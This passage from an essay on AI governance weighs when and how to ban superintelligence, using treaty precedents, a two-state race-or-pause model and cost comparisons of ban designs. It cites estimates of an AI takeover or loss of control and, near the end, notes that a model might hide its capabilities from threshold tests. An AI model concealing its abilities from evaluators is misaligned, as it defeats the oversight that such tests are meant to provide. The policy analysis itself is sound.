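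*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that smooth progress in AI is no reassurance, and compares it to nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to 0.99 new ones, the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations. Someone watching the average rise from 0.97 to 0.99 would have seen nothing alarming.

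Ball disputes the comparison. In Shapira's recording, he told Tegmark that every general-purpose technology improves itself, since people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that none has escaped human control. Tegmark replied that humans have always been part of those cycles of improvement and have set their pace.

The unknown threshold is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it doesn't settle when to impose a ban. The same reasoning would have supported a ban in 1996, and it would still support one after another century without superintelligence. The sceptics dispute how close the danger is, and legislators need to estimate that to choose a date.

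### Standards written without experience

Ball thinks the usual American sequence works well. Companies build a technology, people use it, courts deal with the harms, and officials gradually turn the experience into standards. He told Tegmark that officials who write the standards first tend to make them "unrealistic and burdensome". He also complained that the FDA tests drugs on large groups because its founders assumed that a disease takes much the same form in everyone. Researchers now know that one patient's cancer differs from another's, but the people who run large trials have an interest in keeping the old system.

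Tegmark agreed that it was right to introduce cars first and add seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits later. But he argued that technology eventually becomes so powerful that one mistake is too many. Governments don't wait for an accident before banning shops from selling hydrogen bombs, and he can't start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory just by promising to be careful. He thinks superintelligence is well past that point.

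Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster whose damages exceed everything a company owns. He would rather guard physical bottlenecks, for example by making firms that synthesise DNA screen their orders for pathogens. The two men differ most over how likely an AI disaster is. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills huge numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if there is no regulation.

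The hydrogen bomb is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Congress first passed a law to control nuclear materials in 1946, after its members had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima the year before. Weapons that governments restricted before anyone had used them, or before they worked, are better precedents.

### Weapons that governments restricted early

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and rockets that could carry them into orbit, but as far as anyone knows neither had put one there. That year's Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It still allowed countries to fire nuclear missiles through space and operate military satellites.

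That ban has apparently held, but countries gave up little by accepting it. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only occasionally, costs more than a missile in a silo, and is harder to maintain. When the Soviet Union wanted to be able to attack from an unexpected direction, it deployed a missile whose warhead would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and American officials accepted that this did not breach the ban. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

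Governments restricted weather modification in 1977, after it had already been used in war. From 1967 to 1972 the United States flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Indochina to try to wash out North Vietnam's supply routes, and nobody established how much extra rain fell. The 1977 convention forbids the hostile use of environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. It allows research and peaceful cloud seeding, and arguably small-scale seeding in wartime. No country has been shown to have broken the convention, but no army has learned to steer a hurricane, so governments have had little to gain by breaking it.

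Blinding lasers were much closer to being used in battle. In 1995 the American army was developing one that fitted onto a rifle, and a Chinese state company was offering a portable model for sale. That October, countries agreed a protocol that banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser the same autumn, and no large-scale use of blinding lasers has been confirmed since. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and they have since developed others that shoot down drones.

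The laser protocol is the best evidence for acting early, because it stopped a product that two countries were ready to make while few people earned a living from it. But armies gave up little, since they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier. All three agreements also required little sacrifice because they restricted a use or a deployment and left countries free to develop rockets, cloud seeding and lasers. This makes them similar to an outcome ban, so they offer little guidance on a precursor ban. None of them forbade something that governments badly wanted, whereas some governments and companies badly want superintelligence.

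### When rival states would prefer a moratorium

Governments might still give up something they want if they feared it enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race for superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. If a pausing state wins, there is none. The result depends on four variables:

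- The capability gap is how far one state leads in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can override a lead.

Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85, and L the chance that a state would lose if both made the same choice. A state will join a pause that its rival is observing if

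C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1.

A second formula gives the much higher value of C at which a state would pause even if its rival was racing. The table applies both formulas to evenly matched states, for which L is 0.5.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
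| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race otherwise. A lead makes agreement harder. If the stronger state would win 80 per cent of the time, the weaker one has so little to lose by racing that it joins a pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 3.1 times as bad as victory would be good.

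In the second row, doubling the uncertainty roughly halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes attractive, because neither state can be confident of gaining from a sprint. Governments might therefore agree to a pause more easily now than after researchers have worked out how to build superintelligence. The last column shows how much harder it is to justify a ban by one country alone. The Sanders-Casar bill would bind American companies first, although MeriTalk reports that it also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

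The model is less useful for estimating the cost of a ban. In it, someone always wins the contest, even when both states pause, so a moratorium always ends in a safe superintelligence. The model leaves out fixed costs and the possibility that nobody can ever build superintelligence. The states choose only once, so neither can wait and decide later. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban.

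Yudkowsky and Soares expect more agreement than this. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that any government that understood the danger would join out of fear for its own survival. They concede that leaders who saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction might gamble. In the model, cutting the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent raises the first threshold in the table from 1.6 to 2.9. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force as a last resort against governments that refuse, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, a war fought to prevent it would be the worst mistake a ban could cause.

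### Paying now or paying later

Suppose, in the illustrative units used earlier, that a precursor ban costs 0.6 a year if governments start now, and 1.2 a year if they start in ten years, when more money depends on AI and training needs fewer chips. Over forty years, the early ban costs 24. The later ban costs 36 over its remaining thirty years, but governments pay that only if they still want a ban by then. If the probability of that is w, the expected cost of waiting is 36w, so the early ban is cheaper only when w is above two-thirds.

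That assumes nobody ever repeals the early ban. If governments repealed it after ten years because they found it unnecessary, it would cost 6 + 18w on average and would be the less costly choice whenever w was above one-third. Much of the argument about timing therefore depends on how easily people could undo the ban.

Waiting may also be fatal, because the later ban could come too late. If a ban would avoid a harm of 120, each percentage point of that risk adds 1.2 to the expected harm of waiting. If w is one-third, an early ban that nobody would repeal is better than waiting only if the risk is above 10 per cent. For people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible, the risk is zero, so the reply gives them no reason to support a ban now.

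### Cheaper designs

Congress can also choose a design that costs less in the early years, such as the ban in the Sanders-Casar bill without the pause, or something milder than either.

| Design | Cost it cuts | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome ban | Nearly all lost work while nobody can build superintelligence | Time to act before the system exists |
| Ban triggered by measured capabilities | Restrictions on work below the trigger | Protection if the tests miss the danger or the trigger is too high |
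| Ban with a sunset clause | Decades of an outdated rule | Protection if legislators fail to renew it |
| Preparation without a ban | Lost work and most legal lock-in | Any legal barrier until a later law passes |

An outcome ban addresses the worry about growing opposition, because it would already be law by the time companies had more money to fight it. It does not address cheaper training or the unknown threshold.

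A triggered ban comes closest to being free. Congress would pass it now, but it would stop companies from going further only after tests showed that AI had reached a stated level. If AI never reached that level, the country would pay for little more than the tests. However, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, write that nobody has settled which thresholds would be appropriate. A sketch from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats such thresholds as educated guesses that people refine as they learn. It suggests using demanding tests to check whether a model has reached them, such as having it guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

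Companies already set triggers for themselves. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself as too permissive, impossible to measure and easy to escape. It proposes a halt once an independent body, using METR's method, finds that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two months. Two months is more than 300 hours of work, but METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Testers would need much longer tasks before anyone could enforce such a rule, and a model might hide what it can do.

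Congress could also back out as the trigger approached. In 2010 it passed a tax on expensive health insurance that was due to start in 2018. Employers and unions disliked it. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it.

A sunset clause has a similar weakness, because the vote to renew the ban would come when the industry was richer. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. When they considered renewal in 1907, aircraft had become far more promising, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and the great powers bombed one another's cities in the First World War.

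Preparation would mean registering large collections of chips, developing ways to verify how they are used, requiring companies to report incidents and drafting a treaty in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want much more than this, agree that people must prepare now to make use of any warning. Preparation would shorten the gap between the warning and the ban, but the ban would still come too late if the first dangerous system appeared unnoticed in a laboratory.

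The history of nuclear testing gives some idea of what preparation can achieve. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They could not yet reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the treaty of 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. The United States meanwhile paid for a worldwide network of seismographs. By 1996, when governments finished a treaty against all nuclear tests, detection was much better, but for political reasons that treaty has not come into force. The seismograph records also gave geologists some of the best evidence for plate tectonics.
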